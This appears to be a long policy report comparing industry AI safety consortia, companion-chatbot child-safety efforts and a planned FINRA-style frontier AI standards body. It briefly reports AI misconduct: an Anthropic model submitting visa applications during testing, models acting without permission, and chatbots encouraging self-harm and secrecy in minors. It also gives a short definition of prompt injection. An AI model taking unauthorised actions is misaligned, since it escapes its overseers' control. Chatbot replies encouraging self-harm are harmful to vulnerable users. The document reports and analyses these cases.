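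Harms that emerge over a conversation have become easier to score. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations. They used 809 measures of how a model affects people's health, learning, relationships and other parts of life. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of evaluations. The experts' majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

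Like AILuminate, ImpactBench measures how models behave rather than what happens to people, since a simulated user can't become dependent on a chatbot. When MLCommons chose its hazards in 2024, it could reasonably have considered emotional harm too hard to test, but that argument is now much weaker.

The order in which harms enter a benchmark matters because companies work on what their customers can compare. MLCommons says MLPerf helped make AI systems almost 50 times faster, and Sinha and Croak hoped that safety benchmarks could similarly "align research, engineering, and even marketing across an entire industry". Publishing a test in the academic literature is not enough, because developers may not use it. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that developers and others had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models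 by March 2024.

A single grade can also hide what the benchmark leaves out. MLCommons designed it for people without technical training who are deciding whether to buy or release a system. Ghosh and colleagues describe the benchmark's limits at length but report that they had not adopted one safeguard, a prominent statement that the prompts cover only a small part of what users might type. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which catalogues the ways benchmarks mislead people, grew out of the trial version's list of problems that could create a false sense of safety.

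### The Coalition for Secure AI

CoSAI aims to protect AI systems and their data from attackers. It followed Google's own Secure AI Framework, and Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* describes a year of work to assemble the coalition. The leading sponsors at launch were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal, according to Security MEA's *Tech Companies Set up Coalition For Secure AI*. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI were among the other founders. A year after launch, CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations.

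The charter, CoSAI (2024), covers the theft of models, the corruption of training data, attacks that extract private information from a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make a model misbehave. The topics it excludes include "misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content generation" and anything else in "content safety". Hallucinations are false statements that a model makes up, and phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money.

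Most of these exclusions make sense for a group of security engineers, who have no special knowledge of discrimination or elections. But lack of expertise can't explain the exclusion of malware and phishing, which members such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks deal with every day. CoSAI helps organisations defend themselves against attackers who use AI, but it doesn't address how to stop its members' models from writing malware.

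CoSAI started with three workstreams and later added a fourth:

- **Software supply chains:** recording who trained a model and how, so that users can detect tampering
- **Defenders:** deciding which defences to invest in as AI makes attackers more capable
- **Governance:** checklists and scorecards for assessing security and privacy risks
- **AI agents:** secure ways to design them

By its first anniversary, CoSAI had published principles for secure agents and a framework for defenders, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). It has since issued guidance on agents' identities and access rights, and set up a group on the security of code written with AI. In May 2026 it published a shared responsibility framework. In cloud computing, such frameworks divide security duties between suppliers and customers. Suppliers benefit if customers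 take on more duties, so who drafts this document matters more than who writes a guide to detecting tampering.

### Whether other consortia cover the rest

CoSAI committed in its charter to working with the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and others to avoid duplication. Cisco, a founding member, likewise presented the coalition as a complement to existing initiatives in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*. CoSAI's narrow scope does little damage if other consortia deal with what it leaves out.

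| Harm CoSAI excludes | Work by other consortia | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or abusive content | MLCommons tests for hate | Abuse that develops over a long conversation |
| Malware | The Frontier Model Forum works on advanced cyber threats, and MLCommons tests for help with hacking | Little, at least as a subject |
| Phishing | MLCommons tests for help with fraud and scams | A separate score for phishing |
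| Misinformation | The Partnership on AI has guidance on labelling synthetic media | False claims in text |
| Hallucinations | MLCommons tests for defamation and missing disclaimers | Whether ordinary answers are true |
| Bias | The Partnership on AI has published guidance, and MLCommons has studied gender stereotypes | A finished test that compares models |

The division of labour works fairly well for hate, malware and phishing, and poorly for misinformation, hallucinations and bias. MLCommons mostly tests the first three with prompts from users who want something harmful, so a company can treat these harms as misuse. The other three can affect someone who asks an ordinary question, and in that case the product is at fault. This pattern is consistent with members preferring to study other people's wrongdoing, but misuse is also easier to score.

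Neither difficulty of measurement nor self-interest fully explains why the consortia have done so little on hallucination. Testers can score it, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, includes it in an index that compares models. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce it, since customers want accurate answers. Developers may regard accuracy as a matter of quality, on which they compete, rather than as a safety problem to solve together.

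Organisations outside the consortia have taken up some of the other neglected harms. The Stanford tests cover discrimination, and Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* announces that the fact-checking charity is building a public benchmark of leading models' output. These efforts help, but they do little to excuse the consortia's neglect. CoSAI named several partner bodies in its charter without saying which would deal with which harm, so nobody is responsible if a harm goes unstudied.

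Vidgen and colleagues noted in April 2024 that the MLCommons benchmark did not test for security problems, such as threats to the confidentiality of models and data. The Coalition for Secure AI took up that subject three months later.

Gaps in one consortium's list of harms can also carry over to another's. The AI Alliance, an industry group that CoSAI named as a possible partner, reproduces MLCommons' hazard definitions in its own guide. A developer who relies on those definitions will find detailed rules on hate speech and erotic chat but none on treating people equally.

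## Child-safety coalitions and companion chatbots

Several industry coalitions on child safety have treated sexual abuse imagery made with image generators very differently from the harms of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Companies made joint commitments against the imagery in April 2024, about 20 months after capable generators became free to download. Companion chatbots reached the public at about the same time as those generators. Children can become dependent on them, and some have encouraged self-harm or drawn children into sexual conversations. The first shared safety tool made for such conversations appeared only in July 2026.

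### The Tech Coalition

The Tech Coalition is a trade association that works against online child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, it has 60 member companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. All 11 directors on its 2026 board work for members. Members also provide its funding, and it accepts none from governments. ProPublica's *Technology Coalition Inc* lists revenue of $4.3 million and spending of $5.6 million for 2024.

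The Tech Coalition began regular meetings on generative AI in 2023, and 26 members later joined police and child-safety experts at a briefing in Washington. One result was a template for companies that report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that works with police. Companies can use it to include the prompt and say that AI made the image, which helps investigators prioritize real children. A second template covers abuse images that a developer's own testers produce while red teaming.

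The coalition launched Lantern, its largest programme, in November 2023. A company that finds an offender can share a signal, such as an account name or web address, which other companies check against their own users. In one case, the payments company Block used Meta's signals to find 18 Cash App accounts with suspected links to the sale of abuse material. Police later made several arrests in the wider investigation.

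| Lantern | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | Almost 300,000 | Nearly 1 million |
| Accounts acted on | More than 100,000 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content acted on | More than 7,000 | 17,778 |

The number of signals shared through the Tech Coalition's Lantern program more than tripled while action against accounts fell by over two-thirds, according to the coalition's *2024 Annual Report* and *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of success. Sharing also carries a privacy risk, because one service could pass a mistaken signal about an innocent person to another. In its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, the consultancy BSR recommended blocking bulk downloads and limiting how long Lantern keeps personal data.

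The coalition also runs a research fund with Safe Online, a charitable fund for child protection. By the Tech Coalition's *Building the shared knowledge base*, they have put more than $2.75 million into 16 projects. Their 2024 round was entirely about generative AI, but it was worth only $220,000, according to Safe Online's *Gen AI and Child Online Safety*. It paid for three projects:

- The University of Kent is studying how AI-generated abuse material affects the people who seek it out.
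- Western Sydney University is asking young people what they want from AI safety policies.
- SaferNet Brasil is interviewing teenagers about the misuse of generative AI by their peers.

### The Safety by Design commitments

On 23 April 2024, ten companies promised to build protections against AI-generated abuse material into their products. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined that July. The organisers were All Tech Is Human, a network for people working on responsible technology, and Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting abuse material.

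All the companies agreed to report on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended a report every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. By March 2025, Thorn was moving to annual reports from companies "who choose to participate" (Thorn, 2025), which is weaker than the original promise.

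The quarterly reports are more informative than most voluntary reporting because Thorn published what each company had failed to do. By January 2025, Civitai, which hosts image models made by other people, said it had caught over 252,000 prompts that broke its rules and removed 183 models optimised for making abuse material. But Thorn noted in all three reports that Civitai still needed to assess models before hosting them. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no new progress, citing other priorities.

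Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual update, mostly reports combined results, such as "hundreds of thousands" of blocked attempts. Thorn did not verify any of the companies' data. Outsiders can check some of the promises much more easily than others.

| Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish progress | Yes |
| Mark images as AI-generated | Yes, by inspecting files, though users can strip simple labels |
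| Keep models built for abuse off a hosting site | Partly, by searching the site |
| Report abuse material to NCMEC | NCMEC can compare a company's figure with the reports it received |
| Remove abuse material from training data | Only if the data is open |
| Test models for this kind of misuse | Hardly, because a successful test may produce illegal images |

Laws against possessing child sexual abuse material are a serious obstacle to testing companies' safeguards, because they also restrict the researchers who could do the testing. Thorn wants governments to permit supervised testing. It also recommends specialised detection tools, and has an interest in doing so because it supplies one, called Safer. The recommendation may still be right, since Thorn found that ordinary filters for adult content can miss abuse material. It also found that a model may learn to combine innocent pictures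 of children with adult pornography even if its training data contains no abuse images.

### ROOST

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that gives away safety software, mainly for organisations that cannot afford to build their own. It launched at the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, according to ROOST (2025). That is over twice the size of the AI Safety Fund. Its founding partners included Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, along with Eric Schmidt, the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Discord's chief legal officer chaired the board.

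ROOST launched as large platforms were cutting back their own safety work. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* expressed hope that the project might begin to reverse those cuts. ROOST started with child protection, first planning tools to detect, review and report sexual abuse material. Its promises are easier to check than those of the other two coalitions, because anyone can download and test its code. It is harder to establish whether platforms use the code and whether it protects anyone.

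### How concern about companion chatbots grew

Research on the second harm began with adults. The main events since then are:

- **December 2022:** Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of emotional dependence among users of Replika, a companion chatbot.
- **February 2024:** Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company in October.
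- **May 2025:** More than 50 organisations urged Congress and technology companies to protect children from harmful chatbots, as Lucas (2025), in *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*, reported.
- **August 2025:** Forty-four state attorneys general demanded stronger protections for minors, according to Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Miyares Puts Big Tech on Notice*. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI.
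- **September 2025:** OpenAI promised safeguards for teenagers by the end of the year, a week after the lawsuit, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry.
- **October 2025:** California enacted S.B. 243, the state's law on companion chatbots. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. ROOST and OpenAI released a general moderation model that can also screen for self-harm.
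- **January 2026:** OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) merged their competing California ballot measures into one that would restrict manipulation through emotional dependency.
- **March 2026:** OpenAI released safety policies for teenagers' apps through ROOST, as The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reported.
- **May 2026:** Common Sense Media opened a Youth AI Safety Institute, partly with AI companies' money.
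- **July 2026:** ROOST and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, released a tool for catching dangerous chatbot replies about suicide.
- **August 2026:** The Tech Coalition announced its research fund's first grant on AI companionship.

The claims in the lawsuits are allegations, and a death after long conversations with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But some of the alleged replies are plainly dangerous. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* summarises the complaint of a teenager known as J.F., who allegedly began cutting himself within weeks of starting to use Character.AI. According to the complaint, one bot described self-harm as briefly feeling good, and another discouraged J.F. when he said he planned to show his parents his scars.

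Tests also suggested that the problem went beyond a few cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 1,200 prompts on ChatGPT, and more than half of the replies contained harmful content, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*.

The FTC (2025) sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children, how they approve characters and how they make money from users' engagement. The inquiry had no specific law-enforcement purpose, but the FTC could require the companies to answer, a power no coalition had.

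California's S.B. 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit output, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Other states followed quickly. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills nationwide that year, 16 of which had become law.

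### The first joint work on chatbots

The July 2026 tool from ROOST and Mila is a small model that developers can run on an ordinary computer. It checks each chatbot reply for harmful guidance about suicide or carelessness toward a young person at risk. Mila (2026) describes it as an early version. Because it checks replies one at a time, it cannot detect a child's growing dependence over several weeks. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) acknowledges that "almost none" of the tools meant to protect young people were built with companionship in mind.

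The Tech Coalition's grant went to Sameer Hinduja's team at Florida Atlantic University for a survey of roughly 3,500 American teenagers. According to Safe Online (2026), the team will ask whether conversations with chatbots turn sexual, encourage secrecy or isolation, or lead to sexual extortion. Safe Online chose the subject with the coalition's members. The study and two others share just over $240,000, so an equal split would give each about $80,000. The AI Safety Fund's smallest biosecurity grants were more than four times that amount.

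This research is useful, but it is about how chatbots overlap with sexual exploitation, which the coalition already covered. Its main questions do not include self-harm or ordinary emotional dependence.

The Youth AI Safety Institute has a much broader remit. It started with an annual budget of $20 million, CNN reported, more than three times what the Tech Coalition spent in 2024. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and philanthropists, but the companies have made no joint commitments through it. Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that runs the institute, says funders have no say in the research, though the institute's website says some of them make products it tests. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press, so company money did not require flattering ratings.

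### Measuring the delay

| Step | AI-generated abuse images | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Product reached the public | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | September 2022 (Character.AI) |
| First joint commitments | April 2024 | None found by late 2026 |
| First grant from the Tech Coalition's fund | May 2024 | August 2026 |
| Time from product to grant | 21 months | 47 months |

The delay would be longer if counted from Replika, which is older than Character.AI, and shorter if counted from clear evidence of harm to a child. The first grant on companionship came almost 22 months after Setzer's mother sued. The comparable delay for images would start in 2023, when the Tech Coalition's members were already discussing the problem, and would be 16 months at most. The difference is much smaller on this measure, but companies still acted sooner on images.

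Coalitions' attention also varied by the type of chatbot harm. MLCommons had tested single chatbot replies about suicide since April 2024, before the first of these lawsuits. Safety by Design partly covers sexualised conversation, since it includes "other sexual harms against children", and Thorn raised the problem of sexual chatbots in its October 2025 update. Emotional dependence has received the least joint attention, and no coalition has released a tool or standard for it.

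### Illegal content and engagement

One explanation is that companies cooperate soonest on content that is already illegal and that none of their products depends on, such as child abuse images. A mainstream company gains nothing from these images and risks prosecution, so it gives up little by helping its rivals remove them. By the same reasoning, companies cooperate last when a harm comes from the engagement that keeps users on a product.

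Dependence is different because a chatbot that feels like a close friend can also be a successful product. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a Senate committee that companions are designed to create attachment and maximise engagement, a combination he called "insidious" (Torney, 2025). Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) blames companies desperate for returns on their AI investments. Even ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), which opposes bans, warns about features that reward children for spending more time with a chatbot.

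The record on images also supports this explanation, though less obviously, because cooperation slowed when a safeguard affected how a company did business. Civitai's business is hosting other people's models, and checking each one before hosting it would add cost and delay. Thorn also found almost no use of provenance records in openly released models, and inconsistent checks by model-hosting sites and search engines. Companies do not always cooperate even when the material is illegal. xAI, whose Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of children in early 2026, was not among the Safety by Design signatories.

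Some companies did accept limits on engagement, which is evidence against this explanation. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, and OpenAI backed a ballot measure on emotional dependency. But both acted after lawsuits, and OpenAI had first proposed a competing measure. Critics remain wary of rules that companies help to write. In June 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised a New York chatbot bill partly because it was "not by the industry it regulates".

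### Whether the harm is too new, vague or hard to measure

The newness of companion chatbots explains little of the delay. Character.AI opened to the public only a month after Stable Diffusion, although evidence of serious harm to children took longer to emerge. The Tech Coalition can also respond quickly to new threats. Its 2026 grants included one on networks that abuse children for sadistic pleasure, a problem Safe Online calls one of the least understood in the field.

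The difficulty of defining the harm is a better excuse. The law can define abuse images, but it is hard to say when a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot becomes unhealthy. Anthropic, which funds research on users' wellbeing, acknowledges that the industry lacks clear standards for conversations about companionship or a mental health crisis. Some behaviour is easier to define, however. The New York bill would bar chatbots from encouraging minors to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults, and a coalition could have agreed to the same rule.

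Dependence on companion chatbots is also difficult to measure because it develops over many conversations. Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them, develops the same way. When the danger came from human offenders, the Tech Coalition and a member company were willing to label 50,000 conversations, containing more than 4 million lines, for a Korean-language grooming detector. The coalition also accepts imperfect measures of its own success. It counts "mileposts", or safety steps that members report taking, because it considers the effect of prevention inherently hard to measure.

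Companies are responsible for part of the measurement problem. They hold the conversation records, and Torney told senators that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty that could discourage independent testing (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, 2025).

The strongest alternative explanation for the industry's speed on AI-generated images is that the institutions to handle them already existed. The Tech Coalition had staff, members and a working relationship with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children before image generators appeared, and it could add AI-generated images to that work. No comparable industry body dealt with children's emotional dependence on chatbots. This probably explains much of the speed on images, whatever the companies' motives.

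It does not explain why no such body appeared after the first lawsuits. Three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also have staff on the Tech Coalition's board, and the Forum set up a research fund within three months of being announced. By May 2026 a self-regulation centre linked to BBB National Programs had begun to address chatbots and young users, according to Privacy + Security Forum's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026), but several states had already passed laws.

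California will require some information that the coalitions have not collected. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*. People harmed by a violation of the law can also sue.

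## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Partnership on AI can fine a company that ignores its guidance. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body that might have more power over its members. The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the AI companies reportedly intend to go ahead without one.

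### What the companies have said

Google has publicly favoured the FINRA model since June 2026, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for federal AI governance. According to Thomas (2026), Google called its version a "FARO". Thomas had suggested a federally supervised body of this kind in April.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay calling for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Independent technical experts would review the models, industry would pay, and the federal government would oversee the work, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of SpaceX praised the idea. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also published plans. All three plans included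 independent testing and a US-led body but differed on the federal government's role, as Constantin reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).

In its statement on 15 September, OpenAI named Anthropic and Google as its partners in the work and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

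### What anonymous sources have said

Almost all the more specific details come from unnamed sources. On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks. Eleven days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, also in The Information, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

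The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried a detailed retelling by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four proposed tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- deciding how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

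The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group thought it had too few resources. Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though they could be included later if they developed a sufficiently capable model. Stan noted that reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

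The people under discussion for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

By early December, none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive. The details from September may be out of date.

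### The attempt to get federal oversight

The companies first wanted the government involved, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. According to Stan's account of the anonymous reporting, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. Gold wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) that Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body.

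The White House then reportedly told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. If so, the private authority could be a first step towards a supervised one. It could also become permanent, because a working industry body would give the government a reason not to act.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. David Siegel proposed a similar body to Joichi Ito in 2018.

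Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a non-profit, funded by members' fees, that licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes. It can also inspect, investigate and expel firms, as the Cato Institute (2026) explains. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says it has the functional equivalent of administrative law judges.

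These powers rest on federal law. Nearly every US broker that deals with the public has to join FINRA, so an expelled firm usually has to stop doing that business. To adopt a new rule, FINRA generally files the text with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which asks for public comments and then approves or rejects it. A broker that FINRA fines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

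| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly members' fees and other industry charges | Probably the companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided, and no law requires it |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No outside approval in the reported plan |
| Checks | FINRA's own examiners | Outside auditors, and perhaps its own tests |
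| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not set out |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Unknown |

Like FINRA, the AI authority would be funded by its members and have access to technical staff. Its greatest weakness is probably that membership would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms and can lose one without much effect. If three companies funded the AI authority equally, it would lose a third of its budget when one left.

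A voluntary body can still have some power. Large customers or insurers might require its certificate, and a company that falsely claimed to meet its standards could face legal action for deceiving consumers. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have to be careful about competition law. SEC supervision gives brokers some protection when they agree on common rules, whereas three AI companies that jointly delayed releases or shut out a rival would have no comparable protection.

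### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, days after the report on the planned authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate agreement with Trump. It calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The agreement is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it was described as "morally binding". It leaves room for Congress to legislate later.

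The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
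| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board committee is also weaker than the others, because companies need only aim to meet the date and can miss it without breaking the promise.

The accord could create demand for what the planned authority would offer. Six companies will need auditors, and buyers will want to know whether the companies' audits are comparable. Outside audits would also address a weakness that the Future of Life Institute found in several companies' safety frameworks.

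The companies are due to hire their auditors before the authority is likely to be ready to certify any, so each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. If the authority then bases its standard on these first contracts, the standard will mostly repeat what the companies had already agreed to, much as the Forum drew its biosafety threshold from its members' existing policies.

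The accord also covers a different group of companies. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives reportedly opposed the federal version of the authority, signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft, two members of the Forum, did not. If the White House is satisfied with audits that companies arrange separately, the three planners will have less reason to build a joint body.

### Which harms it would cover

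The companies have not published a list of harms for the authority, but its remit seems close to the Forum's. Hassabis named cybersecurity and biological threats as subjects for testing, and the plans for technical controls due by the end of December cover the same two areas, according to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

Both the accord and the government's recent demands cover models that act without permission, a subject on which the Forum has no separate workstream. The White House wants controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Its AI task force told companies in October to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa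 applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The authority may therefore give more attention than earlier consortia did to failures of the companies' own products, which would be an improvement.

None of these public clues concerns discrimination, harm to children, privacy or jobs. Omitting them would matter more in a standard than in a research programme, because a standard determines what companies must measure and auditors must check. A company could pass every required test without comparing how its model treats men and women, then cite the certificate when asked whether the product was safe.

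Tests before release are a poor way to find some everyday harms. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations and holds 50 million conversations a day. It would give such advice 500 times a day, yet a test of 12,000 similar conversations would have only an 11 per cent chance of producing even one example. Reports from users after release would be much more likely to reveal the problem. The definition of an incident may therefore affect the authority's agenda more than its list of tests does.

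FINRA's remit is broader than the comparison usually suggests. Its rules cover threats to the market and ordinary harm to customers, such as a broker recommending an unsuitable investment to a retired couple. The nearest equivalent remit in AI would include harms such as a chatbot giving one person harmful medical advice. An authority that dealt only with possible catastrophes would copy part of FINRA's structure but leave out much of what FINRA does for the public.

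### The case for the authority

Supporters' argument starts with a collective action problem, which an April 2026 article in Lawfare places at the heart of AI risk. A company may not want to be more careful than its rivals, as the escape clauses in some Forum members' safety frameworks show. If every company must spend an extra month testing a model, none can gain an advantage by skipping the tests. Lawfare also reports that 80 per cent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, so supporters can claim public backing for rules, though not necessarily for rules made by a private body.

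The case for the authority also rests on speed and expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves on a different timetable from federal rulemaking. Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial money, mostly from industry, to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale tests.

The existing federal arrangement is also weak. A June 2026 executive order lets developers offer their models for a 30-day review, but the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If Congress and the White House will not create anything stronger, a private body that publishes common standards may be the best option for now.

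### Objections

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-policing by AI labs in remarks at a conference in Amsterdam. Their objection applies more strongly to the reported plan than to the one Hassabis published, because under his plan a federal supervisor could have rejected a weak rule. Much of the supporters' argument also depends on that supervision, because the collective action problem remains unsolved if a company can avoid the month of testing by leaving.

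Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with these labs. But the risk he describes is plausible, because a $5 million test would be a small expense for Google and could keep a start-up or an open-model project out of the market. 李 reports that some people in the industry share this worry.

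Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new bodies. The three founders already belong to the Forum, which could in principle do some of the same work. They therefore need to explain what the authority could make them do that the Forum cannot.

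Federal supervision would not satisfy every critic. An earlier piece in the Washington Examiner argued for abolishing FINRA and similar organisations because they are opaque, unaccountable and hold powers that belong to government. A federal supervisor is useful only if it is willing to overrule the industry and the public can see when it does.

### Choices that would widen or narrow the agenda

| Choice | Narrower agenda | Wider agenda |
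|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only those above a capability threshold | Also those with very large numbers of users |
| Incidents | Attacks and unauthorised actions by models | Any serious harm to users or people affected by a model's decisions |
| Who can report | Member companies | Also users, doctors and independent researchers |
| Auditors' skills | Cybersecurity, biology and model behaviour | Also discrimination, child development and privacy |
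| Choice of auditor | Each company picks and pays its own | The authority assigns auditors and pays from a common fund |
| New subjects | Members must agree | Public directors or a government agency can add them |

The last choice probably matters most. The SEC can add to FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so brokers cannot keep a subject off the agenda by refusing to propose it. If the AI authority needed consensus among its founders, any one of them could keep a subject off the agenda. A board with a majority of public members would reduce this risk, provided they had their own staff and could commission tests.

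A wider remit would cost more and take longer to agree on, and a new body that tried to write standards for every harm at once might finish none. The authority could start with biology, cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by models while accepting incident reports on all kinds of harm. Those reports would give its directors, and any outside researchers allowed to see them, evidence about what to add next.

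## How the consortia's choices compare with research and incidents elsewhere

The table compares the records of the existing consortia, since the planned standards authority has not published a list of harms. "Guidance" means the body has published advice, research, a test or a tool on a harm, and "funded" means it has paid outsiders to study the harm. "In scope" means the harm fits the body's remit but is not the subject of any main output. "Excluded" means the body has ruled the harm out in writing, and a dash means no visible work. The last column combines the Tech Coalition, Safety by Design and ROOST.

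| Harm | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Fund | MLCommons | CoSAI | Child-safety coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | In scope | Guidance | Funded | Guidance | – | – |
| Cyberattacks | In scope | Guidance | Funded | Guidance | Guidance | – |
| Models acting without permission | Guidance | Guidance | Funded | In scope | Guidance | – |
| Discrimination, including by police and courts | Guidance | – | – | Excluded | Excluded | – |
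| Loss of privacy | Guidance | – | – | Guidance | In scope | – |
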